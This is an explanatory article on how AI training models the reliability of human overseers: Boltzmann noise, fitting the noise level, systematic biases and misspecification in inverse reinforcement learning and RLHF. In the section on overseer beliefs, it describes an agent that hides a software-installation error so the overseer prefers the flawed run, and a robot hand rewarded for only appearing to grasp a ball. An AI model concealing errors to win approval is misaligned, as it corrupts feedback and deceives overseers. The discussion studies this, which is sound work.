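# Assumed versus learned models of how reliable human overseers are

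## What it means to model an overseer's reliability

Many AI systems learn what to do from people's preferences, scores, demonstrations and corrections. People sometimes make mistakes in all of these, so any system that learns from them contains a model, explicit or implicit, of how reliable they are. Suppose a person reads two answers from a language model, A and B, and picks A. A may be much better than B, the two may be nearly equal and the person chose in a hurry, or B may be better but A sounded more confident. The choice is consistent with all three explanations, so what a training algorithm infers from it depends on what the designers assumed about the person.

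An *overseer* is anyone whose choices, ratings, demonstrations or corrections an AI system learns from. An overseer who compares or scores outputs is also called a *rater*. An *overseer model* is the system's account of how an overseer's values produce their observed behaviour, including mistakes. Designers can specify this model in advance, or the system can infer some or all of it from data. Researchers disagree about which approach is better, and some doubt that data could ever settle the question.

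A *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number for how much the overseer values it. Nobody observes these numbers directly, but a system can observe the overseer's behaviour. Researchers describe behaviour with a *policy*, a rule that fixes which action someone takes, or with what probability, in each situation. The *planner* is the part of the overseer model that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes the person's biases and limits. A chess player who wants to win but looks only two moves ahead has the same reward function as a grandmaster but a different planner, so the two play different moves.

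*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that this requires an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. They write that most algorithms use one of three very simple assumptions, all of which amount to supposing that the person acts optimally, apart from some noise.

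### The Boltzmann model

The usual way to write "optimal, give or take some noise" is the Boltzmann model. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Under this model an overseer picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(option i) = exp(β·r(i)) / [exp(β·r(1)) + exp(β·r(2)) + … + exp(β·r(n))]

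Here r(i) is the value of option i, and β is called the noise level, although a larger β means fewer errors. At β = 0 the overseer chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that the overseer chooses the best option approaches 1. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1 the overseer picks them about 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, and with β = 4 the overseer picks the best answer about 98% of the time.

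With only two options the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

so only the gap in value matters. For a gap of 1, an overseer with β = 0.5 prefers the better answer about 62% of the time, one with β = 1 about 73%, and one with β = 4 about 98%. Errors also become rarer as the gap widens. At β = 1 the overseer gets a gap of 1 wrong 27 times in 100 and a gap of 3 wrong only about 5 times. The formula therefore contains a substantive claim about people, namely that their mistakes cluster on close calls.

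β also determines how much evidence a click on A provides. If a system starts out treating "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1" as equally likely, then after one click on A, its confidence that A is better should be the same 62%, 73% or 98% for β = 0.5, 1 or 4. Eight raters with β = 0.5 who all pick A, and whose errors are independent, provide exactly as much evidence as one rater with β = 4 who picks A.

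Popular chatbots have been trained using this formula with β left out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs, a network called a *reward model* learns to give outputs scores that predict those comparisons, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern with Atari games and simulated robots, using contractors' comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Its formula divides the exponential of one clip's total reward by the sum of the exponentials for both clips, without a β. The standard formula for language models, given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), also omits β. It is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is the two-option formula above with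 β equal to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) notes that much earlier work, including the 2017 paper, omits β and so implicitly sets it to 1.

A reward model can make up for a wrong overall β by scaling all its scores up or down, so assuming a single β is less risky than it sounds. But the model can't make up for differences between raters in the same way, because the formula gives a careful expert and a tired contractor the same β.

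Christiano and colleagues made one explicit assumption about error, that the human answers uniformly at random on 10% of comparisons, because raters have a constant probability of error even when one clip is far better. For a reward gap of 1, this adjustment lowers the predicted chance of choosing the better clip only from 73% to 71%. For a gap of 10, it raises the predicted chance of a wrong choice from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 20. A single wrong choice on an obvious pair therefore has much less influence on the reward model's scores. They applied the same assumed error rate to every rater.

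### Noise and systematic bias

The discussion so far treats mistakes as noise, which falls on either side of the right answer and averages out over enough observations. A *systematic bias* shifts judgments in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. Agreement among the eight raters above makes up for their individual unreliability only if they err independently. If all eight prefer confident-sounding answers, their agreement is mostly evidence of that shared preference.

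*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A sensible observer would attribute this to the planning fallacy, the well-documented tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, and would not conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

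An overseer model that includes only noise cannot support that conclusion. It accounts for the possibility that the student missed the target, but not for the direction of the error. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. People immediately rule out the second reading because they know which way students tend to err, but the noise model doesn't include that information.

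Assuming a specific bias helps only if it is the right one. If the designers assume that the student discounts hyperbolically, giving far too much weight to immediate rewards, the system might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. Shah and colleagues extend the example to an AI system that deletes the draft so that the student can have the pleasure of writing it again.

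*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) uses a small simulation to show how a model that treats human error only as random noise goes wrong over time. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. Each day, an algorithm uses her behavior to estimate how much she values finishing. One version assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, since an optimal agent who cared would have started on the first day. When she finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because under this model her behavior can only be very random. A version that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

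The problem was that no value of β, the noise level, describes a procrastinator. A badly chosen β was not the cause, because both versions inferred it from Alice's behaviour. But the better version did better because its designers had already thought of procrastination and included it among the possibilities. This approach would not help with a bias that nobody had listed.

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between a system's model of its overseer and the overseer's actual behaviour. Skalse and Abate think some misspecification is unavoidable outside very narrow domains, because the relation between preferences and behaviour is too complicated to write down exactly.

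### Noise, planning and belief

Several parts of an overseer model can be wrong or can be learned, including how noisy the overseer is (β in the Boltzmann model) and how the overseer plans. Planning covers how far ahead they look, how they weigh now against later, and how they judge risks. For example, people offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 typically choose the $110, but 30 days later, when the choice is $100 now or $110 tomorrow, some of them choose the $100. Shah and colleagues use this reversal as an example of something a planner should capture, since an agent with one fixed exponential discount rate would never show it.

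The remaining source of error is the overseer's beliefs about what happened. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the walker knew it was closed will infer that they like walks, when they simply wanted a drink. In AI training, the more worrying false beliefs are about the AI's own behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recount an early RLHF experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. The error came from this false belief; their values were fine, and their choices need not have been noisy.

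Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, build this into the two-option formula. The overseer still makes a Boltzmann choice with an explicit β, but compares the expected values of A and B based on what the overseer believes may have happened, given what was visible. In their example, an agent installs software in two runs that both contain an error, and hides the error in one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that both runs are really worth 0, but the overseer sees a clean log and thinks the run with the hidden error is worth 3. An overseer who knew the facts would choose each run half the time. This one prefers the run with the hidden error about 95% of the time at β = 1 and practically always at β = 4, so a higher β makes the feedback worse in this case.

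A model of the overseer should therefore treat noise and beliefs separately. Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the overseer believed had occurred, so that praise for the misplaced robot hand counts as evidence that the overseer likes grasping. This works only if the system has at least a roughly accurate model of what the overseer believed.

The border between planning and belief is less clear. The late student had a false belief about the future, yet Shah and colleagues count misjudged probabilities among a planner's biases. The most important distinction in practice is between misjudging what will happen and misperceiving what did happen, because an AI system that hides an error directly affects the overseer's perception of what happened.

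### How the question arose

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Assuming optimality left no mistakes to model, but many reward functions could still fit the same behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. In later terms, this is a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind would not single out one answer. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that favour reward functions under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms its alternatives.

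Real demonstrations soon made it hard to assume that people act optimally. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose routes were noisy and imperfect. They looked for a probability distribution over routes that matched the drivers' average use of features such as fast roads and left turns, while making as few other assumptions as possible. This distribution has the Boltzmann form, in which each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. On held-out trips, their model's most likely route covered at least 90% of the driver's actual route in 53% of cases, compared with 43% for a model that picks the fastest route.

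That result is good for predicting drivers, but it is weaker evidence of what they valued. Paul Christiano (2015) built an argument on this gap in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an algorithm with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The algorithm could predict the person perfectly, but it would still have to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, a problem Christiano thought was far from solved. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better, the system needs a model of the mistakes, so that it knows which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano called this error model "the main affair". He granted that simple error models had been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one point to another,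 but doubted that they would be for designing a city or running a company.

Two years later, Steinhardt and Evans gave a more practical example of the worry, in which someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly, and a model with the right goal but slightly wrong details may well score lower. Training for predictive accuracy alone can therefore favour the wrong values.

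Researchers have since taken four broad positions. Some would fix the overseer model in advance, usually as a Boltzmann model with a single β, and accept that it is crude because it is simple and easy to inspect. Others, including Ghosal and colleagues, keep the Boltzmann form but fit β to data, ideally to *calibration data*, which show how an overseer behaves on tasks where the designers already know the true reward or the right answer. A third, more ambitious approach is to learn how the overseer decides and what the overseer thinks happened. Shah and colleagues tested this approach, and Lang and Forré extend it to beliefs. The fourth position, which is close to Christiano's and was later supported by an impossibility theorem, opposes the other three on the grounds that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes, so someone has to supply a *normative assumption* about which is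 which.

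## The case for fixing the overseer model in advance

Designers who fix the overseer model in advance argue that some assumption about mistakes has to come from outside the data. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that always picking option 1 is optimal both for a person who values only option 1 and for a person who values every option the same. If people can also err, this behaviour fits someone who dislikes option 1 and gets it wrong every time. Watching for longer only adds more choices of option 1. The Boltzmann model distinguishes these cases, because under it an indifferent person would spread their choices evenly, and a person who disliked option 1 would pick it least often.

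If β is fixed in advance, a small number of comparisons is enough to estimate how much more a rater values one option than another. If β is 1 and a rater prefers A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the gap in value is about 1. If β is unknown, the same choices fit a gap of 2 with β = 0.5, or a gap of 0.1 with β = 10. Pitis notes that choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so for one overseer on one kind of task, setting β to 1 loses nothing.

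Anyone can also read a written model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes a simplified version of its model as a program of under thirty lines, and a critic can point to the line that handles impatience. That is much harder with a neural network that has learned to act as the planner, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. A written model also keeps interpreting behaviour the same way as data comes in, so if the inferred reward shifts after a month of new ratings, the designers know that the raters' behaviour changed.

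### Why the Boltzmann form

The Boltzmann model with a fixed β was still the usual written model in 2026. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard approach and adds that the model attributes every departure from the best choice to uniform noise.

The Boltzmann formula is popular partly because several fields arrived at it separately, and Pitis collects their derivations. In one, a person perceives each option's value with some random error and picks whatever looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, this yields exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. In another, from economics, the formula describes someone who limits how much they learn about the options because learning takes effort. Pitis adds a proof that, given at least three options, an agent satisfies a certain set of axioms if and only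 if it chooses by the Boltzmann formula for some β above zero. The axioms are demanding, and people break each of them at least some of the time.

**Expected utility.** The agent must rank gambles by the average value of their outcomes. The best-known counterexample is the Allais paradox, which *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* states in euros. Most people prefer a certain €500,000 (A) to a gamble with an 89% chance of €500,000, a 10% chance of €2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing (B). Most also prefer a 10% chance of €2.5 million (D) to an 11% chance of €500,000 (C). Let u be the value of each prize, with nothing worth 0. Preferring A to B means

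u(500,000) > 0.89·u(500,000) + 0.10·u(2.5 million)

which simplifies to 0.11·u(500,000) > 0.10·u(2.5 million). Preferring D to C means the exact opposite, so no assignment of values fits both choices. In *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, 49% of 1,199 respondents gave this pair of answers. The effect depends heavily on the set-up, though. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called it fragile, and more likely when the sums are large and hypothetical. Few rating tasks look like that, so this is probably the least worrying violation for AI training.

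**Dynamic consistency** is the axiom that a plan that looks best in advance must still look best when the time comes to act on it. People break this axiom when they plan to wait for $110 but switch to an immediate $100 once the money is near. Evans and colleagues use this pattern to illustrate hyperbolic discounting.

**Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA)** requires that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, not on what else is available. *Deviations of rational choice* recounts an experiment by Tversky and Simonson in which people chose about equally often between a cheap, basic camera and a mid-range one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, roughly a quarter of people chose the basic camera, half chose the mid-range one and a quarter chose the expensive one. The odds between the original two went from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour of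 the mid-range camera, which now looked like a compromise.

A decoy can even raise an existing option's share of choices, as *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains. No Boltzmann model can reproduce this attraction effect, because a new option adds a term to the denominator and so lowers every existing option's share. Researchers have found the effect in many kinds of choice, although *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* notes recent doubts about how robust it is among shoppers.

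Text violates IIA more plainly because many answers are near-copies of each other. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" as an example. Someone who picks "dog" over "cat" half the time should still pick "dog" half the time when "feline" is added, but under IIA its share falls to a third. Pitis gives a larger example with eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann formula gives the paraphrases 91% of the choices and the one distinct answer 9%.

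In Pitis's theorem, IIA also governs how much the agent values having a choice. How often the agent picks an option must depend only on how much value the menu would lose without that option. Together with the other axioms, this makes a menu of ten answers, each worth 1, worth 3.3 at β = 1. Valuing menus this way may be a sensible design for an agent that benefits from keeping its options open, but it is odd to assume that a rater does so.

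Monotonicity requires that the agent choose better options more often than worse ones, and that improving an option never make the menu worth less. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If this person values quitting, they consistently choose the worse option more often than the better one.

The exponential follows quickly from the axioms. If the odds between any two options depend only on the gap in their values, then adding gaps means multiplying odds, because the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. If a gap of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, a gap of 2 must give 9 to 1 and a gap of 3 must give 27 to 1. Only an exponential does this, and the axioms don't determine β, which sets how steep it is.

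With only two options there is nothing to multiply, so any curve that rises suitably with the gap would satisfy the axioms. Pitis says that in RLHF, where raters compare answers in pairs, the formula is natural but IIA doesn't require it. Pitis also presents the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, and doesn't claim that people follow them. The theorem is therefore weak support for using the formula to model overseers. The other reasons to use it are that it is simple and familiar, and that it can be derived from a plausible account of random misperception.

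### Writing the biases into the model

A designer who knows how people go wrong can also build those errors into the model. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where the constant k measures impatience. Their simulated person still makes Boltzmann choices, but the values in the exponent are discounted and averaged over what the person believes about the world. The person is either *naive*, expecting to feel tomorrow as they feel today, or *sophisticated*, foreseeing their own lapses.

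The program then works backwards from behaviour to possible explanations, each of which combines values, beliefs, impatience, a noise level and a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). It computes how probable the observed actions would be under each explanation, multiplies by the explanation's prior probability, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The designers have fixed the form of the bias, and the program infers from the data whether the bias is present and how strong it is.

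In the main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops for lunch at a doughnut shop on the way. She could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop if she had wanted doughnuts from the start. The program infers that Alice is either very noisy or naive, and that if she is naive, she values the café more than the doughnuts, though not by too much.

An example with invented numbers shows where both limits come from. Suppose k is 1, the doughnuts are worth 6, and the café is two steps beyond the shop. Five steps before the shop, the doughnuts count for 6/6 = 1 and a café meal worth V counts for V/8, so Alice sets off for the café only if V is more than 8. At the shop door, the doughnuts count for 6 and the meal for V/3, so she gives in only if V is less than 18. A single walk therefore puts V between 8 and 18, a range that a count of where she ate could not provide.

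In a longer version, the same person eats doughnuts on two walks and on the third takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. Without the discounting, it infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the same three walks, and 54% judged that the person preferred the café, with a reported margin of 7 points either way. They count this as agreement, and it does show that people don't simply go by the most frequent choice. But the margin includes an even split, and the test compares the program only with people's guesses, because the figure on the grid had no known true preferences.

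*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) extends the approach to memory. It models a person who plans well but whose memories of old observations fade or change, so that the person acts sensibly on false beliefs. In the test, a simulated agent sees an object in one room and must then walk to the matching end of a T-shaped maze. The designers specify how forgetting works in general, and the program infers how forgetful this agent is from fewer than 100 steps. It needs so little data because it starts with the maze and the general form of the forgetting, which leaves little to learn.

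### How a known bias can reveal more than rationality

One might expect a biased overseer to be harder to learn from even when the system has the right model of the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often false. They started from the standard equation for optimal planning:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r + γ·V(s′)]

In words, the value of a situation s is the reward r from the best available action plus the value of the situation it leads to (s′), averaged over the possible outcomes and discounted by γ. Changing one part of the equation at a time produced eight kinds of simulated irrationality. For example, distorting the outcome probabilities P makes the simulated person optimistic, and reducing γ makes them short-sighted.

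They tested each kind of bias in 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. A program with the correct model of the person then inferred which of 64 reward functions lay behind up to 30 steps of behaviour. For seven of the eight kinds, at least one strength of the bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. The exception was the kind based on loss aversion, which never helped. This is a generous test, since a single helpful strength is enough to pass it, and many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

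The reason is that rational people with different values often do the same thing. One of their examples takes place on an icy grid with two prizes and a hole that costs 10 points. The prizes are worth either 4 and 1 or 1 and 4, and steps sometimes slip sideways. In a simplified version with invented odds, heading straight for a prize succeeds 90% of the time and ends in the hole 10% of the time, while stepping away from the hole first is worth 3.8. Heading straight for the larger prize is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, so a rational person steps away first whichever prize is larger. An observer who began at 50:50 on which prize is larger is therefore still at 50:50 after seeing that step.

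The optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value) and rescales, with ω = 3.16 in the paper's example. This shrinks the optimist's estimate of the chance of the hole to almost zero. The direct route now seems worth the full 4, which is more than 3.8, so the optimist goes up if the larger prize is up and down if it is down. An observer who knows about the optimism can therefore tell where the larger prize is from a single step.

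Boltzmann noise can be informative for a similar reason. Chan and colleagues consider a choice between an option worth 0 and an option worth 1, 2, 3 or more. A perfectly rational person always takes the positive option, so their choices reveal nothing about how much it is worth. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3, so an observer who sees enough choices can infer the value from the error rate.

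Another experiment used a driving simulator in which a car merges into another lane and an observer must work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. That takes two bits of information, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, those who planned five steps ahead about 0.8, and those who planned seven steps ahead less than 0.01. The far-sighted drivers all merged in much the same way, whereas short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake.

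All of this depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' program modelled biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the results were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby prize because the large one is beyond their planning horizon, and the program infers that the nearby prize can't be much smaller. A rough model of the right bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength worked better than assuming Boltzmann-rationality, and so did assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness. However, these people were simulated, and each had exactly one bias.

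### Overseers who are still learning

Some errors disappear with practice, and a designer can assume this without specifying the errors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries films of every genre before discovering that they like thrillers. A system that treats the early choices as evidence of settled taste will misinterpret them.

Their weaker assumption includes no noise level and requires only that the person's average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then guess that the person's latest choice is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the person's, so the observer's average shortfall also shrinks towards zero. But this method identifies only the best option. Someone who always picks option 1 satisfies the assumption whether the alternatives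 are worthless or just as good, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee recovering the other options' values.

A modified Boltzmann model lets an observer estimate rewards from the choices of a person who is still learning them. At each moment the person chooses according to their current estimate of the rewards, which approaches the true rewards over time. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and inverts the Boltzmann formula to estimate the rewards. With β = 1, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give values of about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, on a scale where they sum to zero. If the person's accumulated error grows like the square root of the number of choices T, the observer's grows at most like √(T log T), with high probability. The observer's average error per choice therefore falls towards zero as the person's early, less informed choices become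 a shrinking share of the record. The guarantee applies only once the person has tried every option, and it is looser for options they rarely choose.

β is still fixed and known in this version. What the convergence assumption replaces is the idea that overseers know what they want from the beginning. It also excludes any bias that experience doesn't cure, and the planning fallacy is a likely example, since people go on missing deadlines all their lives.

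### When the written model is wrong

The main objection to specifying biases in advance is that a wrong bias model can do more harm than a model of plain noise. Strange behaviour tends to make inferences from a noise model less certain, whereas a bias model may produce a confident but wrong explanation, as with the system that deletes the student's draft in Shah and colleagues' example. Christiano also doubts that the list of biases could ever be complete. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be about as hard as writing down a full model of human behaviour.

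Detail also makes a model fragile. Steinhardt and Evans point to language modelling before 2017, when programs that used grammatical structure predicted the next word worse than programs that only counted short runs of words. The structure was real, but small errors in describing it hurt predictions more than including it helped. They also mention a person who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. A standard model of limited information doesn't cover forgetting some strings of characters and not others, so a program using it might infer that the person likes resetting passwords.

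How much error a model can tolerate is partly a mathematical question. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers it for the standard models, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives conditions under which a more accurate model always yields a more accurate reward. Designers can also hedge by keeping an unbiased person among the candidate models, as Evans and colleagues did, so that the program can conclude there is no bias.

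Defenders of written models reply that people can at least find a written assumption and change it. IIA is a good test of this reply. Anyone can check it by seeing whether the odds between two options change when other options are added or removed. The nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978, relaxes this assumption by grouping similar options and having the person choose a group before choosing within it. For Pitis's eleven answers, this can raise the distinct answer's share from 9% to nearly half. But the economist Gérard Debreu had described the problem with near-duplicates in 1960, and in 2026 Pitis still knew of no one who had developed RLHF with nested choice.

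## The case for fitting the noise level to data

Designers can leave β at 1 when there is one overseer and one kind of task. But most AI training uses many overseers, and sometimes several kinds of feedback. Designers who use a single β for all of them assume, for instance, that steering a robot is as easy as picking the better of two videos. Ghosal and colleagues argue that designers should instead measure β for each kind of feedback. This is difficult because choices don't reveal β directly.

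### What choices leave open

Suppose a rater prefers A to B 80% of the time. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the two-option formula into

ln[P / (1 − P)] = β × (r(A) − r(B))

so in this case β × gap = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The gap is 1.39 if β = 1 and 2.77 if β = 0.5. Ten thousand more comparisons would only make the figure of 1.39 more precise. The same holds for a whole reward function, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged.

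A is better than B either way, so a system that only has to pick the better answer can ignore the ambiguity. This is why errors in β count as harmless in some theorems, which cover only whether the inferred reward ranks policies correctly. The scale matters when the system weighs the reward against a quantity with its own units. If delivering A instead of B has a downside worth 2 units of reward, A is the better choice when the reward gap is 2.77 but not when it is 1.39. RLHF involves a similar trade-off, because training usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Developers tune the strength of that penalty by hand, so they can correct an error in the reward's overall scale without noticing it.

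When a system has a prior over the size of rewards, the choice of β changes its conclusions and not just the units, because the prior has units too. If gaps above 2 are rare under the prior, the system will accept an estimate of 1.39, but it will treat an estimate of 2.77 as partly luck and shrink it.

Scale also matters when a system combines several kinds of feedback. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals. One method trained a separate model on each kind of feedback and averaged the results. The other fitted a single reward function to all the feedback, with a separate error model for each kind. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly optimal, averaging scored 55 and the joint fit 100 on a grid with a cliff. On a grid with a trap, they scored 47 and 95. Mismatched scales explain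 only part of the difference, because the joint fit also lets one kind of feedback fill gaps left by another.

### Raters who share a reward

A second rater can supply some of the missing information. Suppose this rater picks the better option only 60% of the time, so that β × gap = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If both raters value A and B identically, the gap cancels out when we divide one product by the other, so the first rater's β is about 3.4 times the second's. But the two β values could be 1 and 0.29 with a gap of 1.39, or 2 and 0.58 with a gap of 0.69, and no number of further comparisons would distinguish these cases.

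The ratio is enough to weigh the raters' votes against each other. One vote from the careful rater counts as much as about 3.4 votes from the other.

Ignoring the ratio can even reverse a ranking. Suppose answer C is better than a reference answer by 1, and answer D is better than the same reference by 2. The careful rater (β = 1) compares C with the reference and picks C 73% of the time. The other rater (β = 0.29) compares D with the reference and picks D 64% of the time. A reward model fitted with β = 1 for both raters will put C at 1 and D at about 0.6, ranking the worse answer higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters on the same pairs would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the ranking.

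*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm that estimates the raters' β values and the values of the options together. If the raters share one set of values and differ only in β, as the paper assumes, the algorithm can recover the ratios between their β values from ordinary choices, without calibration data. In a test where people advised an agent on its actions and the agent used the learned values as its reward, the algorithm outperformed methods that treat all raters as equally reliable.

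Estimates of a rater's reliability depend heavily on the assumption that raters share the same values. If one rater prefers short answers and everyone else on the project prefers long ones, that rater will often disagree with the others on pairs where length and quality favor different answers. An algorithm that assumes shared values can only treat this disagreement as noise, so it will assign a low β to a rater who may be perfectly consistent. Asking the same question twice would help, because a noisy rater, unlike one with different preferences, tends to contradict their own earlier answers.

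### Ways to fix the unit

Estimating β requires a unit of payoff that is set separately. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) analyzes what happens when the designers assume such a unit. In its two-player zero-sum game, each player responds to the other according to the Boltzmann formula, and an observer has to infer the payoffs from their moves alone. The paper uses the temperature τ, which is 1/β. The ambiguity is the same as before, because a careful player with little at stake behaves exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake.

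In their model, each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, and the observer wants the weights. The method has three steps:

1. Count how often each player picks each action.
2. For each action, take the logarithm of its frequency relative to a reference action. This equals the difference in expected payoff divided by τ, which gives a set of linear equations. Solving them by least squares yields the weights divided by τ.
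3. Assume that the list of weights, treated as an arrow, has a particular length. This separates the weights from τ.

Suppose step 2 gives (3, 4), which has length 5. If the true weights have length 1, then τ = 0.2 and the weights are (0.6, 0.8). If the true weights have length 10, then τ = 2 and the weights are (6, 8). In either case, the second feature matters a third more than the first.

Virk and colleagues prove that, once the length is known, the weights and τ have a unique solution if the players do not choose completely at random and the equations contain enough independent information to determine every weight. With N observed moves, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many moves. The proof also requires every action to have at least some minimum probability, because the logarithm of a very rare action's frequency is unstable. In simulated games,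 the errors fell at almost exactly the predicted rate.

Virk and colleagues also compared their method with one that assumes a value for τ. The true τ was 2, and the true weights had length 1. With 10,000 observed moves, their method had an average error of 0.12, and a method given the true τ had 0.14. Assuming τ = 1 raised the error to 0.50, and assuming τ = 4 raised it to 1.04. These errors are almost exactly what a pure change of scale would produce, since halving a list of weights of length 1 moves it by 0.5 and doubling it moves it by 1. The wrong τ therefore barely affected the relative importance of the features, although Virk and colleagues present the result as evidence that τ must be estimated. Their own method got the scale right because they had given it the true length. When they gave it a wrong length, the estimate of τ was off by the same factor, while the direction of the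 weights stayed accurate.

Choosing a length is a harmless convention for a single overseer, but applying the same length to two overseers assumes that both care equally strongly overall. Any difference in how consistently they choose is then attributed to carelessness, even though one of them may simply have more at stake.

The difference in value between two options can also be measured in money. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) considers households that compare schedules for shifting their electricity use. Its main analysis sets β to 1, but the paper also outlines how to measure β by attaching known payments to the options. Suppose a household prefers schedule A to schedule B 80% of the time, but is split evenly once B comes with an extra €1. The gap in value between the schedules is then €1. An 80%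 preference means that β × gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so β is about 1.39 per euro.

To keep the mathematics simple, Landolt and colleagues analyse a version in which the two schedules are identical and only the payments differ. This version probably wouldn't work well with people. Almost everyone takes the larger of two payments for the same schedule, so the estimated β would be huge and a poor measure of how carefully the household compares laundry schedules. Attaching the payments to different schedules would avoid this problem, although a euro would still be worth more to some households than to others.

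Prior knowledge about a person can also help in estimating how noisy their choices are. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Liu (2026) uses what is already known about a person's attitude to risk to jointly estimate their utility function and the size of their errors from pairwise choices.

### Measuring β with known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β more directly. They give people a reward function, ask them to act on it, and record how often their choices are suboptimal. Because the experimenters know the reward, β is the only unknown.

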